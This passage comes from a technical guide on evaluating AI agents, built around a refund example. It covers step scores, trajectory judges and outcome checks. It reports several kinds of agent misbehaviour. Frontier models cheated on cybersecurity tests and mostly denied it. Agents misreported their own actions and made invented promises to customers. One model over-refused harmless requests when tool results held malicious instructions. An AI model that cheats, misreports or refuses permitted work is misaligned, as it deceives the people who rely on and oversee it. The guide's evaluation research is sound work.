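The theorem's C captures the first way offline scores mislead, which is that the agent gets into situations the recordings hardly cover. Careful employees rarely mistype an order number, so recordings of their work would contain few failed lookups. If the agent causes many of them, C is large and the guarantee weakens. If the recordings contain none, the second assumption fails and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even a perfect offline score then doesn't show the shop whether, after a failed lookup, the agent would reread the number or tell the customer that her order doesn't exist.

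The other cause, which η measures, is valid actions that receive no credit. Yang and colleagues give an example with one decision and three possible actions. In a refund version of that example, the recorded employee finds the order by its number. Searching by the customer's e-mail address works just as well, but paying the refund without finding the order is wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
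| Finds the order by number (recorded) | 20% | 40% |
| Finds the order by e-mail address (valid) | 70% | 10% |
| Pays without finding the order (invalid) | 10% | 50% |
| Offline score | 20% | 40% |
| Actual success | 90% | 50% |

Agent B has twice the offline score because it chooses the recorded action more often, but it is also five times as likely to take a wrong action. If the recording is correct, an action that matches it is reliably valid, but one that differs may be either an error or another valid way to do the task.

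This matters particularly when developers train an agent on step scores. Yang and colleagues compared training runs with and without KL regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which had learned from the recordings. The penalty limits both causes of failure by keeping the agent's behaviour close to that of the people in the recordings. The correlation between offline and online scores was 0.76 across intermediate versions of their 3B and 7B models. It was 0.89 for versions trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it.

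Finding a described button on a screen is a simpler skill. It takes one step and has one right target, so errors can't accumulate and no valid alternative goes uncredited. Scores on two tests of this skill had a correlation of about 0.98 even without the penalty, although both tests were offline.

### Why OpenCUA's step scores track task success

Wang and colleagues report a closer link between step scores and task success. Their offline test contains 100 tasks recorded on Windows and macOS, with about 18 steps each. They removed redundant actions from the recordings and added other valid actions at each step. They compared agents' step scores with their success on OSWorld, an online test on real desktop software, where agents had 15 steps per task. Success on OSWorld rose with the step scores, roughly following a power law. The table gives the figures for five of the agents.

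| Agent | Correct steps, offline | Completed tasks, online, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The order is almost the same in both columns, except that OpenCUA-7B beat OpenAI's agent offline but not online. Wang and colleagues explain that their own models had an advantage offline because their training data resembled the test, much like the GUI-Libra models on AndroidControl.

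Three differences help reconcile these results with GUI-Libra's. Wang and colleagues accept more than one action per step, so they credit many of the valid choices that a single recording would count as errors. Their 15-step limit also gives agents less time to drift into unfamiliar situations and less time to recover from errors. Wang and colleagues themselves expect the link to hold under a low step budget because agents have less time to recover. Finally, their agents differ greatly in ability, and agents that complete 4% and 26% of tasks are easier to rank than two versions of one agent that are a few points apart. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since GUI-Libra still found an overall correlation of 0.76.

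Even in OpenCUA's test, the step score doesn't measure the probability of avoiding a fatal error. If every miss by OpenCUA-32B were fatal, its 79.1% accuracy would give a success rate of 3% over 15 steps. Over seven steps, roughly the average length of its successful runs, the rate would be 19%, still below the 29.7% it achieved. Differences between the offline and online tasks may explain part of the gap, but it also suggests that the agent repaired many of its misses or that they did no harm.

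Raising the limit beyond 50 steps barely helped OpenCUA-32B, which completed 34.1% of tasks at 50 steps and 34.8% at 100. Most tasks needed fewer than 50 steps, but Wang and colleagues also found that agents wasted the extra steps on repetitive loops and failed to notice their own mistakes. Training one of their models on more reflective reasoning, which included identifying and correcting earlier errors, raised its success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. They suspect better self-correction was the reason.

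A team can use action matching to reject a clearly worse version without complete runs, especially if the matching accepts several actions per step. The team does need complete runs to choose between two versions that perform similarly. Sager and colleagues recommend task success as the standard measure for comparing agents. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports single-step success and task completion separately, even on recorded data.

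### AgentProcessBench

Labelling an agent's own steps solves the problem of the single recorded answer, but the scores depend heavily on the labelling rules. Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench to test how well language models can label steps, but we can also learn a lot about the agents from its human labels. They chose 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), open-ended research (GAIA), function calling (BFCL) and simulated customer service (τ²-Bench). Five models attempted every task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps to label.

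Each step received one of three labels:

- **+1** for a correct step that advances the task. This includes noticing an earlier error and correcting it.
- **0** for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable.
- **−1** for an incorrect or harmful step, such as misreading a tool's result, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action without changing the approach.

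An *error-propagation rule* also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. In the kettle case, the lookup of order 4417 would receive −1 and the corrected lookup +1. If the agent had instead told the customer that her order didn't exist and asked her to contact another shop, those steps would have received −1 too.

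Five of the seven steps in the kettle run would be correct, or 71%. This average gives equal weight to the swapped digits, which led to one extra call, and the false promise, which led the customer to write again. The individual labels are more useful than the average for finding the fault.

Two people with computer-science degrees labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767. They could consult official solutions and suggestions from three language models, which may have pushed them towards the same answers. Fan and colleagues therefore had another group label 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of the steps, so the suggestions probably had little influence.

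Successful runs often contained harmful steps. Their share ranged from 3.8% of steps in the function-calling tasks to 14.0% in HotpotQA. Some of these steps would be silent faults and others corrupt successes. Failed runs also contained many correct steps, such as 47.3% of the steps in failed customer-service runs.

The share of correct steps can make a weak agent look better than it is. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest of the five models, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. The error-propagation rule strengthens this effect. Suppose one agent takes three good steps, makes a mistake and gives up, while another takes six good steps, makes a mistake and spends five more steps on its consequences. Both fail and the second gets further, but the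 first scores 75% and the second 50%.

The position of the first error is often more informative. In HotpotQA and GAIA, it was frequently the first step, for example because the agent wrote an invalid tool call. In the customer-service tasks, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. A developer would fix these problems in different places.

Language models were worse at finding the first error in a trajectory than at labelling steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its reasoning mode was the best of the 20 models tested as graders. It gave the same label as the human experts on 81.6% of the steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of the trajectories. Models generally graded too leniently, and neutral steps were especially hard to label because the value of a step such as a search may only become clear later.

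Graders can also disagree about where a step begins. *AgentAtlas* asked eight models to find the critical error in short invented runs. They named the exact step in 9% to 15% of cases, but were within one step in 77% to 94%. Some may have pointed to the tool result that revealed the error instead of the decision that caused it. A developer who uses step labels for diagnosis first needs to define which of these counts as the error step.

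Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help to choose the best of eight attempts at a GAIA question. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the grader, choosing by the predicted final result gave 56.6% correct answers. Using step labels to choose among the attempts that looked successful raised this to 64.2%. Removing the error-propagation rule lowered it to 50.9%, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning as the grader, removing the rule raised the figure from 49.1% to 52.8%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so that last improvement would be two questions.

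### Asking, refusing, stopping, confirming and recovering

Some of an agent's most important decisions are about whether to act at all. The table below applies the six control decisions from *AgentAtlas* to the refund agent.

| Decision | When it is right | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The task is clear, authorised and safe | The order, damage and identity are all clear |
| Ask | Missing information would probably lead to a wrong action | The customer has bought two kettles and doesn't say which one cracked |
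| Refuse | The request is harmful or beyond the agent's authority | Someone wants a refund sent to a card that belongs to another person |
| Stop | The task is complete or impossible | An employee has already refunded the kettle |
| Confirm | The action is sensitive or hard to reverse | The refund would also cancel the rest of the order |
| Recover | Something has gone wrong and needs repair | The order lookup returns an error |

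Action matching handles most of these badly. A person who records a demonstration normally knows the task and how to do it, so they have little reason to ask, refuse or recover. The action format may not even include such steps. GUI-Libra's agents have 13 types of action and OpenCUA's have 12, including clicking, typing, waiting and ending the task, but none for asking the user a question or requesting approval. Even when an agent can ask, there are many good ways to word a question, and matching against one recorded sentence would reject most of them.

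Stopping is easier to test, and OpenCUA's results show why it needs a separate score. OpenAI's agent ended the task at the right point 80.0% of the time, while a smaller model, Aguvis-7B, never did. Aguvis-7B still had an average step score of 52.4%, because ending the task is only one step among many. A refund agent with the same weakness might issue a refund correctly and then issue a second one.

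Knowing when to ask for clarification can improve an agent's results. *AgentAtlas* cites *Ask or Assume?* (2026), which tested coding agents on software issues with missing details. An agent system that asked when it was uncertain resolved 69.4% of the issues, up from 61.2%.

Agents can also be too cautious. In the *AgentAtlas* experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right control decision in 95% of situations, the highest score of eight models. On a separate set of tasks where the tool results contained malicious instructions, it scored only 0.28 for continuing with the legitimate work, because it refused too many harmless requests. A language model wrote both the situations and the correct answers, and the paper warns against using the results to rank models. The results still show why a team should count unnecessary refusals separately from missed refusals.

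The control-decision test also listed the six options, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. With that list, seven of the eight models scored between 87% and 95%. In a related test, the models had to name the type of failure in a run, and their agreement with the answer key fell by 15 to 40 percentage points when the prompt no longer listed the possible types. An agent in real use has no such list and has to detect for itself that a request is ambiguous.

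Few benchmarks measure these decisions directly. *AgentAtlas* audits 15 agent benchmarks and gives full marks for measuring control decisions only to τ-bench and ToolSandbox, which both simulate conversations with users. The marks are one team's judgement, and the paper's text and table list partly different benchmarks.

A shop can fill the gap by writing situations instead of recording demonstrations. For the customer with two kettles, code can check that the agent sent a message and did not issue a refund, and an LLM judge can check whether the message asks which kettle she means. Confirmation is harder to test this way, because whether the agent should ask before paying may depend on what the customer agreed to five messages earlier. The grader therefore has to read the conversation from the beginning.

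## Grading whole trajectories

Because a trajectory grader reads the whole run, it can find faults that depend on how several entries fit together. The refund agent could commit four kinds:

- *Wrong order.* The agent pays the refund and then verifies the customer's identity.
- *Omission.* The agent confirms that the customer qualifies, replies that it is looking into the matter and stops. Every step it took was right, and the refund it never issued has no entry in the record.
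- *Repetition.* The agent runs the same policy search six times. Any one of the searches would be reasonable.
- *Inconsistency.* The agent reads that refunds take five to ten working days and promises the money within two.

Adding up step scores can hide all of these. The order of the steps doesn't change the sum unless the grader considered earlier entries when scoring each step, as AgentProcessBench's error-propagation rule requires. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing step has no score.

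### Comparing a run with a reference path

One way to grade a trajectory is to compare it with a *reference path*, a list of tool calls that someone has approved for the task. For the cracked kettle, the path could have four calls: verify the customer, look up order 4471, search the policy and refund $38. Two calls match if they use the same tool with equivalent arguments, and each call can match only once. If the reference path has m calls and the run has n, the usual measures are:

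- *Exact match:* the run has the same calls as the reference path, in the same order, and no others.
- *In-order match:* the run contains every reference call in the right order, but may have other calls in between.
- *Precision:* the number of matching calls divided by n.
- *Recall:* the number of matching calls divided by m.

In the kettle run, the agent made five calls because it first looked up order 4417. The table shows scores for this run and three other ways it could have gone.

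| Run | Exact match | In-order match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle run, with one failed lookup | No | Yes | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| All four calls, but the identity check comes after the refund | No | No | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| No policy search | No | No | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Order found by e-mail address instead of number | No | No | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Precision and recall ignore order, so the run that paid before checking identity gets full marks on both. The last run did nothing wrong but scores worse, only because it used a valid alternative to the reference path. Action matching on single steps has the same problem. In-order match allows the kettle run's extra lookup, but it also passes a run with an extra refund. None of the four measures covers the false promise of two days, because the reply isn't a tool call.

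*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested path matching on a simulated refund desk. To handle a case correctly, a scripted agent verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, refunded or passed the case to a person, and then replied. On the scripted agent's runs, a rule that required this exact sequence caught all 50 runs in which a second order lookup had replaced the policy step, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

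It worked much less well when a language model ran the desk. Of 47 runs that had passed a separate set of coded checks, the exact-order rule flagged 27, mostly because the agent handed the case on more than once. A lenient version that allowed extra calls still flagged 17, and in all of them the agent had handed the case to a person without checking eligibility. The desk's procedure requires that check before any money moves, and no money moved in these runs, so it is debatable whether they were faulty. A reference path is most useful where the procedure allows only one sequence.

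### Coded rules over the record

Code can also check, without prescribing a path, conditions that every acceptable run must meet. The refund shop could require a successful identity check for the same customer at some point before the refund. Every run in the table except the one that paid first would pass, including the one that found the order by e-mail.

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, applies this idea to agents that answer questions from company records. A person reviews a list of conditions for each type of question, such as which files the agent must check and which it may not open. Code then compares the conditions with the agent's recorded searches and reads. There are three types of question:

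- Did something fail to happen? An agent that says no report exists must have searched the places where the report would be.
- Could a certain employee have known something on a certain date? The agent may use only documents that existed by then and that the employee could open.
- Did one event cause another? The agent must find evidence of both events and name the right connection between them.

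Each run gets an answer score A and a trajectory score T, which combine as

S = (w₁A + w₂T)(1 − v)².

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and v is the fraction of the agent's tool calls that are forbidden reads. The trajectory gets 70% of the weight in questions about absence, 60% in questions about an employee's knowledge and 50% in questions about causes. An agent that breaks the access rules in half its calls keeps a quarter of its score.

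In one case, the agent had to say whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on a particular day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it did not exist. The answer scored 0, the trajectory 0.273 and the whole run 0.191. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same response 0.90 and 0.85, but they had seen only the question and the response, so they couldn't know what the agent had opened. A simple answer key would also have shown that the answer was wrong. The case shows the risk of using judges that see only a reply, but it doesn't test how well they read a full record.

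Flynt's averages are a better argument for grading the path. On questions about absence, the agent's answers scored 0.359 when it could search the records and 0.487 when it had no tools. Without tools it could only guess, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is often right. The answer score gives full credit for a lucky guess, but the trajectory shows that the agent made no searches.

The access penalty needs checking before anyone relies on it. In another case, the agent made seven forbidden reads while working out what a human-resources employee could have known, but the published total of 0.230 is the weighted score before any penalty (0.6 × 0.384).

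Rules produce the same verdict every time and identify the condition that failed, so they are good for diagnosis. But they miss anything that nobody thought to write down. Flynt drafts the conditions from an observed run, so a check that the agent didn't need to make in that run will be missing unless the reviewer adds it. The code also can't detect information that the harness put in the prompt in advance, because the agent never had to fetch it.

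### Finding where a run goes wrong

A developer can use rules to detect runs that broke a condition, but many failed runs break no rule and never reach the goal. For these runs, knowing how far the agent got is more useful.

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites with 1,800 tasks, such as finding and buying a product that meets certain conditions. The software behind each site records the agent's clicks and meaningful actions, such as opening a product page. The researchers use these records to measure how often an agent *finds the target*, meaning that the last item page it opens before acting is the right one, and how often it completes the task after finding the target.

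| Agent | Completed tasks | Found the target | Completed the task after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The first three agents complete about the same share of tasks, but UI-TARS finds the target more often than GUI-Owl and is worse at finishing. Searching is probably the first thing to fix, because all three small agents have more to gain from better searching than from better finishing. UI-TARS, for example, would complete about 49% of tasks if it never failed after finding the target, and about 74% if it always found the target but failed after that as often as it does now.

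Chung and colleagues also compare successful and failed runs of the same task to find the last state they shared. The failed run's next action is a likely place to find the mistake. Most often, the agent opened the wrong item's page. GUI-Owl went wrong with the site's filters in 31% of cases, more than any other agent, while Fara and UI-TARS often went back to the search box. Some agents acted too early. In 10% to 16% of those cases, the small models had skipped a search that the successful run included, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest agents.

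The step where two runs diverge isn't necessarily the cause of the failure, since the agent might still have recovered. Websites in ordinary use also don't provide such a clean record. The refund shop could keep a simpler record of whether, in each run, the agent verified the customer, found the order, read the right policy passage and issued the refund.

A developer can test a diagnosis of this kind by changing one thing and running the agent again. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, did this with computer-security tasks in which an agent had to find a piece of information and use it many actions later. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10 of 15 runs. In nine of those, it had never found the information, so forgetting did not cause the failure, although it had seemed to.

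In a larger test, the researchers then gave some runs a hint about how to search and others a message of the same length with no useful content. The hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%, but it lowered that share with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. A diagnosis drawn from one model's trajectories may therefore no longer hold after an upgrade.

### Testing judges with planted faults

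An LLM judge can evaluate a trajectory without a reference path or a special website, and can in principle detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Measuring how much it misses requires runs with known faults. Mohammadi made such runs by planting faults in the scripted refund agent's work.

The script handled six kinds of case, including full refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, expired deadlines and orders belonging to someone else. The researcher created each faulty run by changing one step and replaying the calls, so that the tools returned genuine results. The simulated payment tool would pay a refund even if the agent had never checked eligibility, as many real ones would. There were 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Each faulty run had a *clean parent*, the same run without the fault.

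Of the 300 faults, 175 were silent and the other 125 were "loud", meaning that they left the desk with a wrong result. Four of the six types, including some of the loud ones, did not change the reply to the customer.

The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, used in two configurations. The *reply-only judge* received the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and was told to judge whether the reply resolved the request. The *step-checking judge* received the entire trajectory and was told to check each step against the procedure.

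| Planted fault | Final state correct? | Reply changed? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Always | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | In half the runs | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | Never | No | 76% | 100% |
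| Stops before refunding or handing over | Never | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Always | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| No fault (clean runs) | Always | No | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge can't have detected any of the refunds paid without an eligibility check, because the request and the reply were identical to those in the clean parent. It flagged about three quarters of these refunds, but in all 151 pairs of this kind where it judged both versions, it gave both the same verdict.

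Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring *paired discrimination*. Let J be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. For N faulty runs τᵢ with clean parents τᵢ⁰,

Δ = (1/N) Σ [J(τᵢ) − J(τᵢ⁰)].

A perfect judge scores +1, and a judge that flags faulty runs no more often than the clean runs they were made from scores 0. On the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge scored 0 and the step-checking judge scored +1. Any model judging only the reply would score 0 on these faults on average, because it would see identical inputs for the faulty and clean runs.

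The reply-only judge seemed good at catching some faults because those faults could occur only where a refund was due, and it tended to flag full refunds even when they were clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full refunds but none of the 50 clean cases with an expired deadline, a non-refundable item or the wrong customer. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's detection rate on the four invisible types fell to between 20% and 26%, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

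Separating silent faults from loud ones doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 45% of the silent faults and 84% of the loud ones, but its paired discrimination was only +0.05 and +0.39. In more than half of the loud-fault runs it flagged, it could not see the fault. To measure how well its judge catches silent faults, a team has to compare the judge's verdicts on faulty and clean versions of the same runs.

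A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, is an extreme example. As a step-checking judge, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a detection rate of 99% but a paired discrimination of about zero.

### Instructions, invented promises and real runs

The step-checking judge had both more information and different instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the two differences separately. A judge that saw every step but was told to report only problems with the reply scored +0.69 on the four types that left the reply unchanged, compared with +1 for a judge told to check each step. The judge with reply-only instructions still caught all the unauthorised refunds, but only 6 of the 50 runs where the agent failed to read the policy. A judge told to check each step but not shown the steps once again achieved practically nothing.

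Even the step-checking judge mostly failed to compare the reply with the record. The invented promises came in four wordings. The judge flagged the one offering a voucher as an apology all eight times, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record contained no subscription. The judge marked all six steps correct and rated the run clean with 92% confidence.

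This kind of fault brought the kettle customer back on day three. Mohammadi's coded checks missed it too, because none of their eight rules covered the text of the reply. Asking the judge to focus on the reply while still showing it every step raised paired discrimination on invented promises only from +0.18 to +0.26. A majority vote of three verdicts from the same judge didn't help, because the judge usually missed the same promises all three times. Larger models may do better, but the shop should test its judge on false promises specifically, because a high score on other faults is no evidence that it can catch them.

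Planted faults are also easier to find than some real ones. When Qwen2.5-14B ran the desk for 60 cases, the coded checks found 13 in which the agent had stopped too early, and no other faults. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The judge and the agent were the same model, which may have made the judge more likely to accept the agent's reasoning.

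### When faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's experiment were faulty, but most runs of an agent in use are likely to be fine. This makes false alarms much more important. If a share π of runs is faulty, and a judge flags a share R of the faulty runs and a share F of the clean ones, then the share of its flags that are right is

πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

The reply-only judge flagged 61.3% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, then out of 1,000 runs it would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and 314 of the 950 clean ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be right. An employee would have to review about 345 flagged runs to find the 31 faulty ones, and the other 19 would remain undetected.

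The step-checking judge flagged 85.7% of faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. That is too few clean runs to show that it never raises false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), in which case only about 55% of its flags would be correct. A team that wants to rely on such a judge needs to test it on many more clean runs than faulty ones.

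### How well judges agree with experts

Tests with planted faults show exactly which of those faults a judge can detect, but they don't cover any others. Other studies compare judges with experts who have read real runs. The judge and the experts usually decide whether the agent succeeded, so precision is the share of runs the judge called successful that the experts also called successful. Recall is the share of runs the experts called successful that the judge also called successful.

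For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents and had experts label each one. The most precise of the 12 LLM judges they tested, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. On a sample of runs labeled by two experts, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge reported a purchase. A longer record doesn't always help a judge, because it includes the agent's mistaken or misleading explanations along with the evidence.

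The results from 2026 are better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) tested six judging methods with five language models on 931 runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, while human annotators agreed with each other on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences. These figures don't show that the best judge is better than a person, because accuracy was measured against final labels that reflected those discussions.

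The most accurate judge simply gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots from the run. For the four models tested both ways, showing 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. The final screen therefore holds most of the evidence of whether a phone task succeeded, but the rest of the run still matters, for example when the agent completes the task and then moves on to another screen.

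Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted. These runs had often failed because the agent ignored a condition in the request or did only part of the task. Differences between judges could shift an agent's rank by up to 13 places.

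By combining grading methods, a team can choose whether to accept fewer failed runs or reject fewer successful ones. With GPT-5-mini, accepting a run when at least three of six methods graded it a success gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Raising the threshold to five methods increased precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

In November, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models on 292 AgentRewardBench runs. The table compares these models with the best judge from 2025.

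| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% |

The comparison is rough, because Subramanian used runs from three of the five original benchmarks and different inputs. Still, the newer judges appear much stricter. They accept fewer failures and reject more successes, so part of the gain in precision comes from a stricter threshold.

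This affects any team that uses a judge to estimate an agent's success rate. Experts considered about 92 of the 292 runs successful, or 32%. The published rates imply that Opus 5.5 accepted only 56, or 19%. The GPT-4o judge of 2025 usually overestimated success instead. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebArena, a set of web tasks, it estimated a success rate of 64.1%, while experts put it at 55.1%. Changing the judge could therefore raise or lower an agent's measured success rate even if the agent stays the same.

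Subramanian also tested *decision models*, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text. The best of them, pplx-decider 1.2, separated successful from failed runs about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. These models are usually much cheaper to run, so a shop could afford to check far more trajectories.

Some questions remain hard for every judge. The generative models in the November test reliably detected when an agent was repeating actions without making progress, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. They scored only 27% to 34% on unintended side effects, such as changing something the user hadn't asked about, although just 19 runs contained any. Repetition is easy to see in the record, but an unwanted change can be a single click among many legitimate ones. In the refund shop, code could find an unwanted change more easily by comparing the database before and after the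 run.

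## Grading the final state

Code can grade the outcome by comparing the shop's database before and after a run, without interpreting the conversation. For the cracked kettle, that outcome is one refund of $38 on order 4471.

An agent can be mistaken or untruthful about what it has done, so its own report doesn't establish the outcome. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. On-screen messages can be wrong too. Anthropic notes that when an agent has to buy something in WebArena, the grader checks the site's own records for the order, since a confirmation page can appear without one.

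In some tasks, such as finding a figure in a report, the answer is the result to be graded. The grader compares it with a known correct answer.

### A database, a test suite and a script

τ-bench, the simulated customer service of Yao and colleagues, compares databases. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following a written policy. The grading works like this:

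1. The test loads a fresh copy of the database and starts the conversation.
2. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools, some of which change the database.
3. When the conversation ends, the grader loads a second fresh copy and makes the correct changes, which the task's author listed in advance.
4. The grader compares the two copies. The agent fails if they differ at all, for example because a refund is missing, went to the wrong card or appears twice.
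5. If the customer needed some information, such as a total price, the grader also checks that the agent's messages contain it.

The kettle run would pass. The failed lookup changed nothing in the database, and the last check covers only required information, so it would miss the false promise of two days.

SWE-bench grades software repairs with hidden tests. Each task comes from a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, but sees neither the fix nor the tests. Afterward, the grader runs two sets of tests on the agent's changed code. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and should still pass if the repair hasn't broken anything they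 cover. The agent succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

One real task concerns a website framework that accepted usernames ending in a line break. The table shows how one test of each kind could work.

| Test | Old code | Correct repair | Bad repair that rejects every username |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass: reject a name that ends in a line break | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pass-to-pass: accept an ordinary name | Passes | Passes | Fails |

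OSWorld covers a whole desktop computer, so no single database or test suite could check every task. Each task starts from a prepared virtual machine and has its own checking script, which runs after the agent stops. According to Anthropic, these scripts inspect files, application settings, database contents and the properties of items on the screen. If the agent had to save a spreadsheet as a PDF in a certain folder, the script could look for the file there and compare its contents with the spreadsheet. The script's author has to anticipate every form a correct result could take.

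### Any route to the right state

None of these checks depends on the steps the agent took. An agent's fix can pass the same tests as a programmer's even if the two are quite different. For this reason, Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than check for a fixed sequence of tool calls.

Outcome checks are also cheap to repeat. Running the agent costs money, but comparing two databases costs almost nothing, and the same final state normally gets the same verdict. If the shop and the agent's developer disagree about whether a refund went through, they can look it up.

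However, the check accepts only routes that end in a state its author considered correct. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. In AgentRewardBench, rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful.

### Good work that fails

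*CORE-Bench* (2024) shows how much a low score can owe to the test. It asks agents to get the code of a published scientific paper running and then answer questions about the results. To allow for randomness, its developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

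m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from a standard statistical table and is about 4.30 for three runs. The interval therefore extends almost five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the three runs gave 80, 82 and 84, any answer from about 72 to 92 would pass. But only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. For the rest, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a rounded answer could fail. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991.

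Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. Replacing the benchmark team's own harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%, according to the team's December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. To correct the grading, the team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online.

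About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the harness, which changed how well the agent worked, not only how the grader marked it. The effect also depended on the model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the team's harness than in Claude Code.

The best agents scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and the grading errors were much less apparent then. A short calculation shows why. Suppose an agent really solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share a of its correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one. The share of recorded failures that are the grader's fault is

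pa / (pa + 1 − p).

If a grader rejects 15% of correct solutions, these wrong rejections make up about 4% of the recorded failures for an agent that solves 20% of the tasks, and 57% for an agent that solves 90%. The same benchmark can therefore be good enough for weak agents but misleading for strong ones.

Other tasks contain requirements that the agent couldn't know about. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that ask for a script without saying where to save it. If the tests check only one location, a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

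A flawed task can fail an agent for following its instructions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks in one of its benchmarks where agents were asked to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. An agent could therefore pass by ignoring the target but not by stopping at it. Anthropic says this put models like Claude at a disadvantage. The error was worse than random noise because it lowered the scores of agents that follow instructions closely.

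### OpenAI's audit of two coding benchmarks

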